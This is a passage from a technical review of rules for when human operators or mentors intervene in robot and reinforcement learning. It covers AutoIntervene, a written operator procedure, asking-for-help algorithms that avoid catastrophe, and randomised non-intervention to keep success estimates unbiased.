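*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates both the takeover and the return of control. Its two-armed robots plan short sequences of movements, and a program compares these plans and the camera images with a memory of the training runs. If the match is poor at two checks in a row, an operator takes over. The program keeps checking what the robot would do, and returns control to the robot after two good matches in a row.

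The thresholds come from six expert runs that the researchers kept out of training. A match is poor enough for a takeover if either its visual score or its movement score would be among the worst 5 percent in those runs. To get control back, the robot must stay out of the worst 30 percent on both. The stricter standard for returning control helps keep control from switching back and forth.

The 5 percent applies to each check, and the program checks five times a second, so a 40-second run has 200 chances for a false alarm. Requiring two poor matches in a row makes false alarms rarer, and there were none in ten undisturbed runs of one task. That result is still compatible with false alarms in up to 26 percent of runs. Of two earlier rules that Tang and Zhi adapted to their robots, one caused false alarms in eight runs out of ten and the other in nine.

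The main experiment compared ways of collecting extra training data for seven tasks, with 25 test runs per task.

| Extra data | Average success | Extra operator control per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 0 |
| Ten full demonstrations | 56.0% | 465.5 seconds |
| Corrections timed by the operator | 68.6% | 179.9 seconds |
| Corrections timed by AutoIntervene | 80.0% | 122.9 seconds |

AutoIntervene used 74 percent less extra control time than full demonstrations. Corrections timed by the operator already saved 61 percent, so most of the saving came from recording corrections instead of whole runs. Automatic timing reduced the remaining time by about a third.

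These times don't include the periods when the robot worked alone but the operator had to be available. Tang and Zhi also kept corrections only from successful runs, so the training data probably lack the hardest recoveries.

### A written procedure for operators

People can follow a rule too, at least roughly. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, the procedure for standardising the timing of interventions is meant to stop operators from correcting every minor mistake, which in the researchers' experience made a robot too reliant on help. It has four steps:

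1. Guide the robot through the whole task for the first three to five runs.
2. When it goes badly off course, leave it to explore until the run times out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice at the same place, intervene on the next run at the earliest point where the error begins.
4. After five failed runs in a row, give a full demonstration.

The operators used this procedure with every algorithm in the study to keep the comparison fair, so the study doesn't show whether the procedure is better than another one.

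The second step probably makes the robot's value estimates more accurate, although the researchers chose it to encourage exploration. Takeovers that end in success inflate those estimates, and unassisted failures can offset the inflation. But the robot acts alone early in training and gets help later, so the data on its unassisted behaviour come mostly from an older, worse policy.

The study's training curves count a run as a success only if nobody helped. This prevents the robot from getting credit for a person's work, but it also excludes runs in which the robot would have succeeded without the help. If a robot would succeed alone in 90 percent of runs, and an operator stepped in on a random fifth of all runs, the curve would show 72 percent. The tests after training were unassisted, so they don't have this problem.

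### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Letting a robot explore is reasonable if the worst outcome is a wasted run. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that must avoid even one catastrophic mistake but can ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the learner's chance of surviving all $T$ steps. The aim is for the learner to survive almost as often as the mentor would, while the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks to zero.

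They first prove that this is impossible in general. For example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation. In each, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly dangerous, and learning which is which in one kind reveals nothing about the others. A learner that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds, so it is wrong on about 45 percent of steps. If a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the learner's chance of surviving is $e^{-11.25}$, or about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly survive.

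The aim becomes achievable if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough that a learner could learn it in a setting without catastrophes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to tasks with rewards, where an action can permanently change what happens next. They prove that the learner's expected shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and its expected number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, $T$, so the average of each per step approaches zero as $T$ grows.

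Their learner asks whenever its situation is too far from every stored situation in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. This is safe only under an assumption called *local generalization*:

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Here $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in situation $s$, and $\mu$ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe. The inequality means that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation $s'$ raises the risk of catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$. The learner must also see its full situation, measure these distances perfectly and know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The mentor need not be perfect, but must always act the same way in the same situation.

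The learner also asks for help at random, with probability $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ at each of $T$ steps, where $n$ is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Over a million steps, the probability would be 10 percent with two measurements, 53 percent with ten, and 97 percent with the 259 in Cai's driving simulator. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

If the learner asks the mentor a question at random on 10 percent of steps and counts each answer ten times, its estimate of how often it disagrees with the mentor is unbiased. When it asks because a situation is unfamiliar, it stores the answer as a safe example, but it updates its policy only if the random draw also called for a question. Updating on every answer would give unusual situations too much weight. The learner never observes rewards, however, so the method as it stands doesn't protect a value estimate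 from bias.

### What each rule protects

The last two rows of the table show the planned looks of clinical trials and Orseau and Armstrong's cap $\theta$ on obeying interruptions.

| Rule | What triggers action | How the rate changes | What it aims for | Are the learner's estimates protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | Difference from the expert, or doubt | Falls if difference and doubt fall | Good imitation, safety | No |
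| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | Follows a set budget | Less human effort | No |
| Conformal rule | Uncertainty about the expert's action | Rises if the expert changes | Reliable uncertainty ranges | Only ranges for the expert's actions |
| AIM | Predicted disagreement with the expert | Falls as the learner improves | Success with little expert time | No |
| UniIntervene | Sustained lack of progress | Falls if stalls become rarer | Reward, minus a cost for human help | No |
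| AutoIntervene | Two poor matches with past runs | Researchers reset thresholds each round | Success with little operator time | No |
| Written procedure | Repeated errors or failures | High at first, then depends on failures | Fast learning | Partly, as a side effect |
| Asking for help | Unfamiliar situation or random draw | Falls towards zero | Reward close to the mentor's | Only agreement with the mentor |
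| Planned looks | Result crosses a threshold | Set by a schedule or error budget | Few false positives | No, but statisticians can adjust them |
| Cap $\theta$ | Any request to interrupt | Share obeyed rises towards 100% | Best policy for the uninterrupted task | In the limit, for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa |

None of the rules here that researchers have tested on learners was designed to limit bias in value estimates. Such bias matters for UniIntervene and the written procedure, where the robots learn from rewards, but it is hardly a concern for several of the other rules, where the learner only imitates and never estimates a reward.

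### Leaving some flagged moments alone

Adding a random draw to an intervention rule could protect the estimates from bias. Suppose a robot arm attempts a task 1,000 times, and a monitor flags 200 of the runs as stalled. Without help, the arm would succeed in 90 percent of the unflagged runs and 30 percent of the flagged ones, so its true success rate is 78 percent. One in 20 flagged runs would damage the arm if nobody intervened.

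If an overseer rescues every flagged run, the learner can't recover the 78 percent. For instance, scoring the rescued runs as failures gives 72 percent.

Suppose a program leaves each flagged run alone with a probability of 10 percent and logs the result of each random draw. About 20 flagged runs continue without help, and six of them succeed. Each counts as ten because only one in ten flagged runs is left alone, so the estimated number of successes is $720+6\times10=780$. Censoring weights in medical trials work the same way. The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of different probabilities, per 1,000 runs.

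| Chance of leaving a flagged run alone | Flagged runs left alone | Standard error of the estimate | Extra failures | Damaged arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | no unbiased estimate | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 4 | 5.6 points | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 20 | 2.7 points | 14 | 1 |
| 50% | 100 | 1.5 points | 70 | 5 |
| 100% | 200 | 1.3 points | 140 | 10 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few runs left alone. Raising the probability of leaving a run alone from 10 to 100 percent halves the standard error but damages ten times as many arms. A probability of 2 percent is of little use over 1,000 runs, because the random error is about as large as the 6-point bias from scoring rescued runs as failures. Over 10,000 runs, the random error falls to 1.8 points while the bias stays at 6, and about two arms are damaged. All 10,000 runs also have to come from roughly the same policy, which is a problem if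 the robot is learning quickly.

The overseer can always intervene at the most dangerous moments and randomize only the rest. Suppose 50 of the 200 flagged runs are recognisable emergencies, including all ten that would damage the arm. If the overseer stops all 50 and lets a random 10 percent of the other 150 continue, no arms are damaged, but the learner has no evidence about what would have happened in the emergencies. The robot might have failed in all 50 or succeeded in all 50, so the success rate can only be narrowed to a range 5 percentage points wide, plus random error. If the robot would have succeeded in five of the emergencies, the range is 77.5 to 82.5 percent on average.

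The program should draw once per stall. With a fresh 10 percent draw at every step, a 20-step stall would almost always be interrupted. The overseer also has to follow the result of the draw, because stepping in anyway when a run looks hopeless brings the bias back.

In the RLIF experiments, a simulated overseer failed to step in about 5 percent of the times it should have, but the learner didn't use that probability to correct its estimates. The program built by Deng and colleagues would be convenient for testing such a correction because it flags stalls automatically and targets runs that are unproductive but not unsafe. Leaving a few of those runs alone should do little more than waste time.
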